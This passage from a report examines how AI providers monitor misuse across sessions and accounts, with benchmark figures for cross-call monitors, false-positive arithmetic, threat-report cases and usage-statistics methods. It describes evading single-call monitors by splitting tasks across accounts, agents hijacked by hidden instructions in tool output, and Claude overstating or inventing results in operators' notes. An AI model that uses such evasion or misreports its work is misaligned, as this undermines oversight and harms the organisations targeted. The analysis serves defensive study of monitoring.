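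### One conversation at a time

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-call monitor that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, scores every exchange and takes very little compute. If the score is high enough, a small language model scores the request and answer together, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

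Reading the whole conversation helps a monitor catch harm when a task has been split into steps. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. Some of the harmful ones involve split tasks, and in others a tool returns text with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and set thresholds so that each flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. On split tasks, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts. The same model caught 96% when it read everything up to that point.

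The benchmark also measures whether the first flag falls in the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful step until it carries out the overall goal. Most configurations caught between 78% and 96% of split tasks, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. For one of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, the transcript contained nothing harmful up to that point.

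A provider that wants to prevent harm may well prefer an early flag to a late one, but an early flag is weaker evidence of purpose because honest users take many of the same preparatory steps. A flag also doesn't show that the user obtained anything. On most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

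Each of these transcripts is a single conversation. When Brown and colleagues spread tasks over separate conversations and accounts, single-call monitors caught the tasks far less often.

### An inventory for each user

*Magnet* combines a user's sessions by recording what the user has obtained so far. The method has four steps:

1. Experts choose the kinds of misuse to look for and list the components that each one requires.
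2. For each session, a language model reads the answers that the user received, but not the user's prompts. It records a 1 for each component that the answers contain and a 0 for each one they don't.
3. The system merges this row of digits into the user's inventory, where a component that has appeared once stays for good.
4. When the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any kind of misuse, the system flags the user.

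If *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the rows for *n* sessions, the inventory is *V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ, where ∨ means "or". The takeover bid can illustrate this, although a provider would have no reason to treat a bid as misuse. Suppose an expert decides that preparing one takes five components:

| Session | Accounts | Loans | Contracts | Shareholders | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: summary of the annual filing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
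| 2: list of loans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: the same list again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: a birthday speech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: translation of a supply contract | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated list and the speech don't change the total. The user has three of the five components, so a 60% threshold would produce a flag that a reviewer could easily check. The designers chose to read answers instead of prompts because people can give any reason for a request but find it harder to disguise what they received.

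The method can find only projects whose components the expert has listed. A provider that had never thought about takeovers would have no columns for them in its inventory and would record the five sessions as unrelated. Even a full row is not proof of a takeover, since a bank or a journalist might collect the same five items.

An inventory that never shrinks will also raise false alarms about busy, honest customers. Suppose each of five components turns up by chance in 1% of an analyst's sessions, independently of the others. The chance that the inventory contains all five is about 1 in 5,000 after 20 sessions, but 49% after 200. A provider could delete old entries, though it would then miss projects that take months. The problem is worst for a reseller's account, which may combine thousands of people's sessions in one inventory.

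*Magnet*'s designers compared it with two other detectors on 336 cases, using the same language model for all three. One detector judged each session alone. The other compressed the user's history to the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known misuse, and the language model then judged those messages together. The published percentages fit a test with 168 cases of misuse and 168 harmless ones, which gives these counts:

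| Detector | Misuse caught | Recall | Harmless cases flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 | 44.6% | 3 of 168 | 1.8% |
| Compressed history | 121 of 168 | 72.0% | 7 of 168 | 4.2% |
| *Magnet* | 126 of 168 | 75.0% | 6 of 168 | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining sessions in any way. *Magnet* beat the compressing detector by only five cases, which is too few to rank them. The designers also tested histories in which one session's messages were repeated many times. The compressing detector's recall was 71% with 15 copies, compared with *Magnet*'s 62%, but fell to 43% with 25 copies, compared with *Magnet*'s 66%. The drop at 25 copies makes sense because copies can crowd other messages out of a short memory. But the compressing detector's recall was 59% with no extra copies, and it is hard to see why repetition would raise it to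 71%. Swings of about ten points in this test may be mostly noise. The paper's introduction says that harmless sessions also weaken the compressing detector, but the paper's experiment found that they made little difference to any of the three detectors.

The compressing design did better in its own developer's test. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared three ways of giving a language model the same material, using 26 scenarios with an attack and 28 without. On the harder of the test's two versions, the model caught 19 of the 26 attacks when it read a memory of 50 selected messages, 14 when it read each session separately, and 13 when it read the complete log in order. Of 14 harmless scenarios written to look suspicious, it wrongly flagged three with the memory, nine with separate sessions, and seven with the complete log.

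The model missed half the attacks even with the complete log, which always fitted easily into its context. A provider that links a customer's calls perfectly therefore also needs a good way to pick out the few that matter.

*Magnet* works only if each person keeps to one user ID, and it leaves the use of payment details, devices and network addresses to later work.

### Grouping traffic from many accounts

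Brown and colleagues avoid the question of who owns which account by grouping conversations according to their content. Their monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary single-call monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
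3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Escalate.** If the request has a fairly high score, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request. The system allows all other requests without this step.

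In step 3, closeness is the dot product *e* · *c*ⱼ, where *e* is the embedding of the request and *c*ⱼ is the centre of cluster *j*. The system starts a new cluster if the largest product is below a set value. In step 4, a cluster qualifies for review if it contains at least *k* conversations above a minimum score and the sum of its *k* highest scores passes a threshold. If *k* is 3, the minimum is 0.3 and the threshold for the sum is 1.1, three conversations that each score 0.4 would trigger a review because their scores add up to 1.2, even if a single-call monitor refused nothing below 0.8.

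Clustering keeps the method fast enough for live use. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. The system rarely runs the slow step, in which a language model reads several conversations. Latency was close to the single-call monitor's for about 99% of requests and noticeably longer for the other 1%. But the provider has to keep the text of suspicious conversations so the system can compare later ones with them.

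To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues took 50 tasks from computer security exercises and had AI agents work on them through separate conversations. They mixed these conversations into harmless traffic from public records of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with fresh samples of that traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, an older language model, so the absolute figures would probably be different with a current one.

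| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-call | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-call | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-call | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-call | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-call | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-call | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The researchers measure recall by campaign (all the conversations that serve one task) and the false positive rate by individual harmless conversation. They count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request in it, so a long campaign gives even a single-call monitor many chances to catch it. This probably helps explain the single-call monitor's 75% recall.

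More harmless traffic makes detection harder, but the drop in recall from over 80% to 65.8% overstates the effect, because the monitor was also flagging fewer harmless conversations at that setting. To keep recall at about 85%, the monitor had to refuse 4.30% of harmless conversations with the larger volume of harmless traffic, compared with about 3% or less with the smaller one. Brown and colleagues report that the cross-call monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

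The cross-call monitor also caught campaigns sooner. At the slow end of the distribution, it took 25.4 harmful steps to detect a campaign, compared with 37.2 for the single-call monitor. Part of this gain comes from the cross-call monitor's higher recall at these settings (85.0%, compared with 68.3%), because the researchers set the detection time for each missed campaign to its full length.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, and Brown and colleagues used what they learned to improve the design. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same attempt across accounts. It flagged more of the harmful requests as related activity built up in other sessions, but extra length within one conversation stopped helping fairly early.

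However, a cluster may not match a single person or project, because any link based on similar text can merge strangers with similar jobs and separate unlike parts of one project. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method works when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence.

### A million legitimate conversations

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse 14,700 out of a million legitimate conversations. If a provider sent those conversations to reviewers instead, and each took ten minutes to read, the work would take 2,450 hours, well over a year for one full-time employee.

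Suppose the same traffic also contains 100 campaigns of misuse. At the recall measured in the test, the cross-call monitor would catch about 66 of them and the single-call monitor about 55. For each campaign caught, the provider would refuse about 223 legitimate conversations with the first monitor and 267 with the second. Looking across accounts would catch 11 more campaigns without refusing more legitimate conversations, but nearly all refusals would still be mistakes. The figure of 66 is probably too high, because Brown and colleagues tested at most 100 legitimate conversations for every harmful one, and this traffic would have 2,000 if each campaign had five conversations.

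The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, depends on how common misuse is. If *p* is the share of cases that are misuse, then:

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

In *Magnet*'s test, half the cases were misuse and 126 of its 132 flags were correct, a precision of 95%. If one user in 1,000 were misusing the service, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 2%. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a common score that combines precision with recall, because researchers choose how much misuse their benchmarks contain. *Magnet*'s headline result is an F1 of 84.0%, but a provider can't use that score to work out how many of its own flags would be correct.

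*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a measured example from a related problem. One detector it tested ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% were attacks, its precision was 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless traffic mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors flagged harmless runs more often when those runs resembled attacks. A provider with many security firms among its customers should therefore expect more false alerts than one that mostly serves travel agencies.

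Anthropic's weapons monitor has a much lower rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be 500 in a million. Cunningham and colleagues give it as a share of all queries, so it may include some real misuse, but the false positive rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. The comparison with 14,700 is not quite fair, because Anthropic counted queries while Brown and colleagues counted conversations. If each conversation had ten queries and errors were independent, about 5,000 conversations in a million would contain a wrongly refused query. Weapons are also a much narrower subject than computer security, where legitimate and harmful work have a lot in common.

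Pramod and colleagues allow a monitor to flag up to 10% of legitimate conversations, which would be 100,000 out of a million. Few providers could refuse or review that many. A provider that needed a rate near 0.05% would have to set a far stricter threshold. The 96% recall was measured at the looser threshold, so it is weak evidence of how much misuse the monitor would catch at the stricter one.

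### Test traffic and live traffic

Tests of cross-account monitoring usually contain far more misuse than a provider would encounter. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies how a provider might use only the content of a week's queries to detect a group of accounts copying its model. Each test week has between 64 and 364 accounts, and 14% to 50% of them are colluding. If 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts were colluding, they would make up 0.05% of the total, a share 280 to 1,000 times smaller than in the tests.

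The harmless traffic also differs from what providers handle. Public records of coding agents and web chats probably contain little repetitive business traffic, such as one script asking the same question about 20,000 invoices. Such traffic could form large clusters of its own, and Brown and colleagues' results don't show how often these clusters would trigger a review. For their experiment, they also counted security exercises as misuse, while noting that they don't think a real provider should necessarily refuse them. On a real service, many people who do these exercises are students, and refusing them would count as an error.

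Pramod and colleagues used one model, Gemma 4, to write all the agents' messages for their benchmark and simulate the tools' replies. Language models also labeled the message where the harm began in split tasks, and a second model's labels matched exactly in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts it checked. The researchers warn that a good result suggests a monitor will catch unintentional policy breaches, but doesn't show that the monitor can withstand a determined adversary. Azarafrooz also rules out any claim about rates on production traffic.

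Comparisons between monitors will probably apply to other settings better than the absolute figures. *Magnet*, Azarafrooz, and Brown and colleagues used different data and models, and all found that a monitor with well-chosen evidence from several sessions caught more than one that read each session alone. Their agreement is some reason to believe the general result, although each team tested its own design on cases it had assembled.

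A provider can estimate one of the two main numbers, the false positive rate, from live traffic. Nearly all of that traffic is legitimate, so the provider can run a monitor without acting on its flags and count them. This is worth doing even after careful tests, because the rate can differ in production. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier versions of their monitor to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

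Recall is much harder to measure, because a provider doesn't know about the misuse it missed. In a test, the researchers know which conversations belong to a campaign because they put them there. A provider could similarly run harmless practice campaigns from its own accounts, hidden among its customers' traffic, and check how many the monitor finds. That would measure recall against a realistic background, though only for the kinds of campaign its staff had thought of.

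## Cases where investigators pieced the purpose together

When a monitor flags activity or an outsider sends a tip, the provider's staff can investigate much more widely than the monitor does. They can read an account's stored history, search the public web and ask other companies what they have seen. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the results as threat reports.

### An espionage campaign against thirty targets

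In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. An orchestrator divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The operators also falsely claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

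Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign and closing accounts as it found them. It did not say when the campaign began, so readers cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

Some of the evidence came from the pattern of calls. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, far more than a person could type. The amount of text going in also differed greatly from the amount coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than explaining things to a reader. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because the filing summary in the takeover log also took in far more text than it produced.

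The investigators had a big advantage over someone reading the takeover log because Claude kept running notes on the whole operation so that the operators could stop and resume it. Something like the finished memo therefore passed through Anthropic's servers. The notes weren't fully reliable, because Claude sometimes overstated its results or made them up. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It also found signs that the operators had handed their access to other teams, but it couldn't follow those teams' work because it could see only what happened on Claude.

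### Fifty organisations and five lines of work

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a larger operation that targeted about 50 organisations. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran five lines of work in parallel, and a lead agent divided some of the tasks among many subagents. One line collected public material such as military publications and regional defence news, partly on an unattended schedule. A journalist or an academic might collect the same material, but doing so suggests a different purpose when the same team is also breaking into computer systems.

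The operators saved target lists and standing instructions from one session to the next. Whatever their software put back into the model's context also reached Anthropic, unlike the takeover script's own records.

Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to this group, how long the investigation took, or who, if anyone, commissioned the work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the case as background to the company's newer monitoring across requests.

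Much of the activity in both campaigns would have been lawful if the targets had agreed to it. A provider can't tell from the calls whether the targets agreed, but it can contact them, as Anthropic did with organisations affected by the 2025 campaign.

### Operations made of ordinary requests

Other operations in the September 2026 report consisted largely of calls that would attract little notice.

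| Operation | What single calls looked like | What led Anthropic to it | What belonged together | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites on six continents | News articles to rewrite in a fixed format | Its inquiries into influence operations | About 70 websites and one Claude account | Which clients paid |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | Batches of headlines, stories and image descriptions | Its own investigations | 29 accounts used by one person | Which channels published all of it |
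| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 short posts | A tip from OpenAI | Several sessions with the same template | Who ran it, and for whom |
| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents | Not stated | Emails to suppliers and briefings for a director | Who some of the final customers were |
| Rocket software in Yemen | Programming tasks spread over many sessions | Its own investigations | Sessions from three weapons programmes | How far the wider programme had progressed |

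Anthropic calls the purchasing requests "individually mundane". The emails to suppliers described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. But the same person also asked Claude to write briefings for a director, which openly presented the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Even with these briefings, Anthropic could confirm the final customer for only some of the orders.

The operator in Kenya used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. The template therefore helped investigators connect the sessions, but only the subject of the posts distinguished the political work from the commercial work.

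In the rocket case, the provider learned something about what happened outside its systems, which is rare. The group test-fired a rocket and came back to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. If the test had succeeded, they might have had no reason to mention it.

The report gives few durations. On 11 September 2025, several of the fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes, which Anthropic cites as a sign of coordination. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so if the company noticed the articles when they were published, it took at least eleven weeks to stop the operation. It may have found them later while looking back.

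According to the report, Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split projects into programming tasks that looked harmless.

### One blocked request

A single call can be enough to prompt an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work would be done at a military institute. That combination led staff to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

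Investigators found that such a request would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a zero data retention service, so much of its traffic would have left no text to review. But its developers also used Claude outside that service while building the platform, and in those exchanges they referred to the researchers as customers. Investigators presumably learned a good deal about the traffic they couldn't read from the programming work that supported it.

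Something similar may have happened with the network of dating apps run on AI characters. The studio behind the apps had also used Claude to build them, and Anthropic drew on developer documentation to explain how they worked.

Anthropic closed the accounts linked to the research platform that same month. The operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. In such a programme, the person making the call would give the wrong end use even when answering honestly.

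### Accounts and services joined at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. OpenAI needed records from both ChatGPT and its API to piece together the purpose. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and get help with a website, and used an API account to automate conversations with the targets. Many of these requests could have come from a real dating company.

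The office paperwork was much clearer. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much money they could eventually take from each victim. One user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI doesn't say which record it found first or how long the investigation took. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

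OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a Russian-speaking programmer opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to a piece of malware and used each account for only one conversation. OpenAI still found the activity through its large-scale abuse detection. The company doesn't explain how it connected the accounts, though it probably helped that every conversation was about the same program. The firm that hosted the code then removed it, which OpenAI could not have done alone.

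A third investigation, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerned an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which could help a competitor train its own models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at low volume on 1 July 2026, jumped on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern, about four each on average. OpenAI connected people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but could not say whether all the operators were one actor. It had matched the requests by what they tried to do, which doesn't establish who would receive the results.

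### Trusting the operators' own words

In many of these cases, investigators learned the purpose because somebody wrote it down. The man behind the invented news in Bangladesh said in an internal message that nobody knew the news was fake. Such statements are useful evidence of what people intend, but less reliable evidence of what they have done.

In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched the web for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several sites, where it had drawn hardany public response. The search supported the claim that the campaign existed, but not that it had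 much effect. If the user had not returned, OpenAI's records would have ended with the refusal.

People who write reports for their superiors also have a reason to exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers an operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which helped OpenAI identify a fake research centre in Latin America. They also asked for help finding local incidents they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the reports. The centre's local employees seem to have believed they were doing genuine research, so they would have unintentionally misdescribed the work.

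### Lawful work behind the wrong account

Ordinary users can be just as hard to recognise. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, almost 300,000 requests arrived this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

One of the people behind those requests was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the engineer broke the law, and the engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was involved. Anthropic received the text of the work, including internal code, but the account details pointed to someone else. It had to discover that the request had been forwarded before it could connect it to the engineer's job. Anthropic doesn't know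 whether Moonshot told its customers.

In another case, Anthropic could see the work but couldn't determine its purpose. A researcher used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new molecules from them, saying the aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. Some of the same material could also help develop a paralysing agent. The classifier let most of the work through by design, and Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably identify intent in such technical fields. It closed the account because the researcher was using Claude from an unsupported region, which it could establish without knowing what the molecules were for.

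### What published cases leave out

These cases show that people do spread harmful projects over ordinary-looking calls, and that investigators can sometimes reconstruct them. They can't show how often either happens, because threat reports can't include operations that nobody noticed, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, saying that they "aren't typical misuse".

Operators are easier to catch when they ask a model to write status reports, keep campaign notes in its context or send requests at inhuman speed. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic treats openly stated malice as a sign that a person is not very sophisticated. The published cases therefore probably make purposes look easier to recover than they usually are.

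The report also includes something closer to a survey, a review of 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial. Anthropic found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the review could include only activity that Anthropic had already associated with those institutions, and it gives no rate for customers in general.

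Outside tips offer a partial check on what a provider misses. Tips led to the discovery of two of the nine influence operations in the September 2026 report, one from OpenAI and one from investigators who study the Russian mercenary group Wagner. If outsiders independently found 20 operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already caught 15 of them, its recall for operations of that kind would be about 75%. The report doesn't give the number of tips about accounts that Anthropic had already closed, so readers can't calculate the actual figure. Even a complete count would mostly cover operations that produce public posts or websites, which outsiders can find, and not those whose results stay inside an organisation.

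## What usage statistics show about API customers

Threat reports cover the few operations that investigators studied closely. For the rest of its traffic, a provider relies largely on statistics, which can describe the traffic on average but not what any one customer is doing.

Anthropic's January 2026 report on the use of its models found that about one in ten API records involved fixing software errors. That could mean every customer uses a tenth of its calls to fix bugs, or a tenth of the customers do nothing else. To learn how a particular account uses the models, Anthropic would have to look at that account. Such an average can help set the prior in the Bayesian calculation described earlier, but only roughly, because it is a share of calls and the prior is a share of customers.

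### Counting uses without reading conversations

Anthropic's method goes back to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), who in *Clio* describe a system that leaves the reading to a language model. It works like this:

1. Software draws a sample of conversations.
2. A language model answers a set question about each one, such as what task the person wanted done, and leaves out names and other private details.
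3. The system turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings.
4. It discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
5. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
6. Staff see the titles and each group's share of the total.

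The cross-account monitors also group conversations by meaning, but they keep the connection to each request so that they can refuse it.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, the system reconstructed the mix of 20 broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 84% on a second set about harmful topics. Claude wrote the test conversations, and real ones are probably messier. In testing, the privacy steps reduced the share of text containing private information from about 10% of a sample of real conversations to 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

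The minimum group sizes can be high. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) required at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts for each category of request that the system created itself. If 200 companies, with one account each, were using Claude to prepare takeover bids, the report would not show a category for that use.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and its own teams use it to study usage across millions of conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic also let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR design studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received categories and percentages but not the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), these studies included no data from API customers.

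Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic also uses the tool for safety investigations, in which it drops the minimum group sizes, can trace results to individual accounts, and includes some API traffic. So the published statistics are anonymous partly because Anthropic chose to make them so.

### API traffic in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, applies this method to economic questions. For each record, Claude picks the closest match from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. The reports compare API traffic with conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

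| Sample period | Size of API sample | Ten commonest tasks, API | Ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | Automated share of API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1 million | 28% | 23% | 77% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million | 32% | 24% | About 75% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million | 33% | 19% | Sharply lower |

"Automated" means that Claude completes a task with little input from a person beyond the instruction and perhaps some feedback. In November 2025, 45% of Claude.ai conversations were automated. API traffic was also more often for work, at 74% compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic puts coding and related tasks at 46% of API traffic in one chapter and 52% in another.

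Some of the categories are specific. Personalised sales emails to businesses accounted for 0.47% of the API sample, or about 4,700 records, and building and maintaining invoice systems for 0.24%. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that the shares for sales outreach and for automated trading had at least doubled in three months. The increase in trading may mean that more customers are running trading software or that the same software is making more calls, but a provider can't tell from these figures whose software it is.

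Anthropic's June 2026 report switched from week-long samples to continuous daily sampling. It found that personal use of the API rises at weekends, as it does in chat. Its main text doesn't update the figures for the ten most common tasks or for automation.

### What counts as one record

In Anthropic's usage data, a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, while an API record is one prompt and its response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic says it analyses each pair in isolation because API requests arrive with "no metadata linking them to prior exchanges". The API key still identifies the account, but one account's calls may belong to dozens of projects.

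The statistics depend on how customers' software divides work into calls. Suppose 999 customers each send one translation request, and one company planning a takeover splits that work into 40 calls. The takeover is 0.1% of the jobs but 3.8% of the recorded calls, and those calls fall into several categories.

Splitting work into many calls can make API traffic look more or less concentrated. A script that processes 20,000 invoices adds 20,000 records to a single task. Claude Code has had the opposite effect, because it splits coding work into smaller calls that the classifier labels as distinct tasks. According to Anthropic, coding's share of API traffic grew between November and February, but the growth was spread over so many categories that the share of the top ten barely changed. Because the 32% and 24% count different things, they don't show that API customers do a narrower range of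 jobs than people who chat with Claude.

The automated share has a similar problem. One prompt and one response can't show much back-and-forth, so a classifier may label the exchange automated even if somebody revised the result ten times. Some of the gap in automated share between the API and Claude.ai is surely real, since scripts often run with nobody watching. The API's automated share also fell later, which suggests that short records don't necessarily make the figure high.

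Claude rated its work as successful in 49% of API records and 67% of Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic suggests this is because people in a conversation can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. But part of the gap could arise because an API record may show only one step of a task. If a program needs six calls to fix a bug, a classifier that reads only the third may rate the work as unsuccessful because the bug isn't fixed yet.

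When Anthropic's own software makes the calls, the company can study whole sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. That division of labour would be hard to find in isolated pairs of prompts and responses.

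The index also omits a lot of traffic. It covers only calls routed directly through Anthropic, so it excludes Claude on Bedrock. The August 2025 sample came from customers who made up roughly half of that direct usage. Customers with zero data retention were probably not among them, because Tamkin and colleagues excluded such customers from their own research. If companies with secrets to protect tend to choose cloud platforms or zero retention, the index under-represents the customers whose end uses are hardest to guess.

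### Forty correct labels

Even if the bidder's calls went directly to Anthropic and the classifier made no mistakes, none of its labels would suggest a bid. It would label the filing as a summary of a financial document, the contract clause as a translation, the table as a check of figures and the loans as data extraction. It would mark all 40 calls as work and as automated.

A random sample would also rarely include the calls together. If customers sent a billion calls that week (an invented figure) and Anthropic sampled a million, the sample would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 40 and less than a 0.1% chance of including two or more.

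Anthropic could instead group all calls by account, but the bidder's group would then contain only one account, and the method discards such groups. This is deliberate, because linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, such as a company's unannounced product plans, is one of the harms Anthropic wants to prevent when it releases data. A secret takeover bid is clearly a non-public activity of this kind.

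Adding a question about end use to the analysis wouldn't help much. Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer for every conversation, even when it has little to go on. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked how each person feels about running and decides that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers to sit still. Asked what the translated clause was for, Claude might answer "contract review", and a percentage based on such answers would mean very little. Nobody reads the underlying conversations, so these errors are hard to catch. Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

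Customers have little reason to supply the missing information. Appel and colleagues point out that API customers pay for every token they send, which encourages them to give Claude just enough context for the task.

Even whole conversations often don't reveal their purpose. Anthropic wrote in the June report that "what an output is doesn't tell you what it's for," and classified 42% of the conversations that produced translations as work and 44% as personal.

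### What providers tell the public

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* concludes, more optimistically, that providers that host their own services can track "why and how" people use the models without compromising privacy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, used more than 150 documents to assess what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models.

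The Economic Index supports the claim that providers can learn how customers use their models. It offers much less evidence that they can learn why, because it mostly separates work from coursework and personal use. Those categories are useful to an economist studying jobs, but they can't show that a clause was translated for a takeover. These conclusions also apply only to companies that run the models themselves, because a company that lets others download a model and run it on their own machines receives no calls to count.

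Partnership on AI found that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing usage information. It rates the progress of the others as limited in one table and moderate in another. The public has more data on AI use than ever, but the prevalence of most kinds of misuse is still unknown. (Providers do report child sexual abuse material.)

More statistics like these would leave much of that gap open. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a person intends, and that it may miss misuse spread over requests to different models. It isn't suited to finding rare behaviour, even when a single case would matter a lot. It also analyses only conversations, so it can't show what people did with the answers.

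### What surveys add

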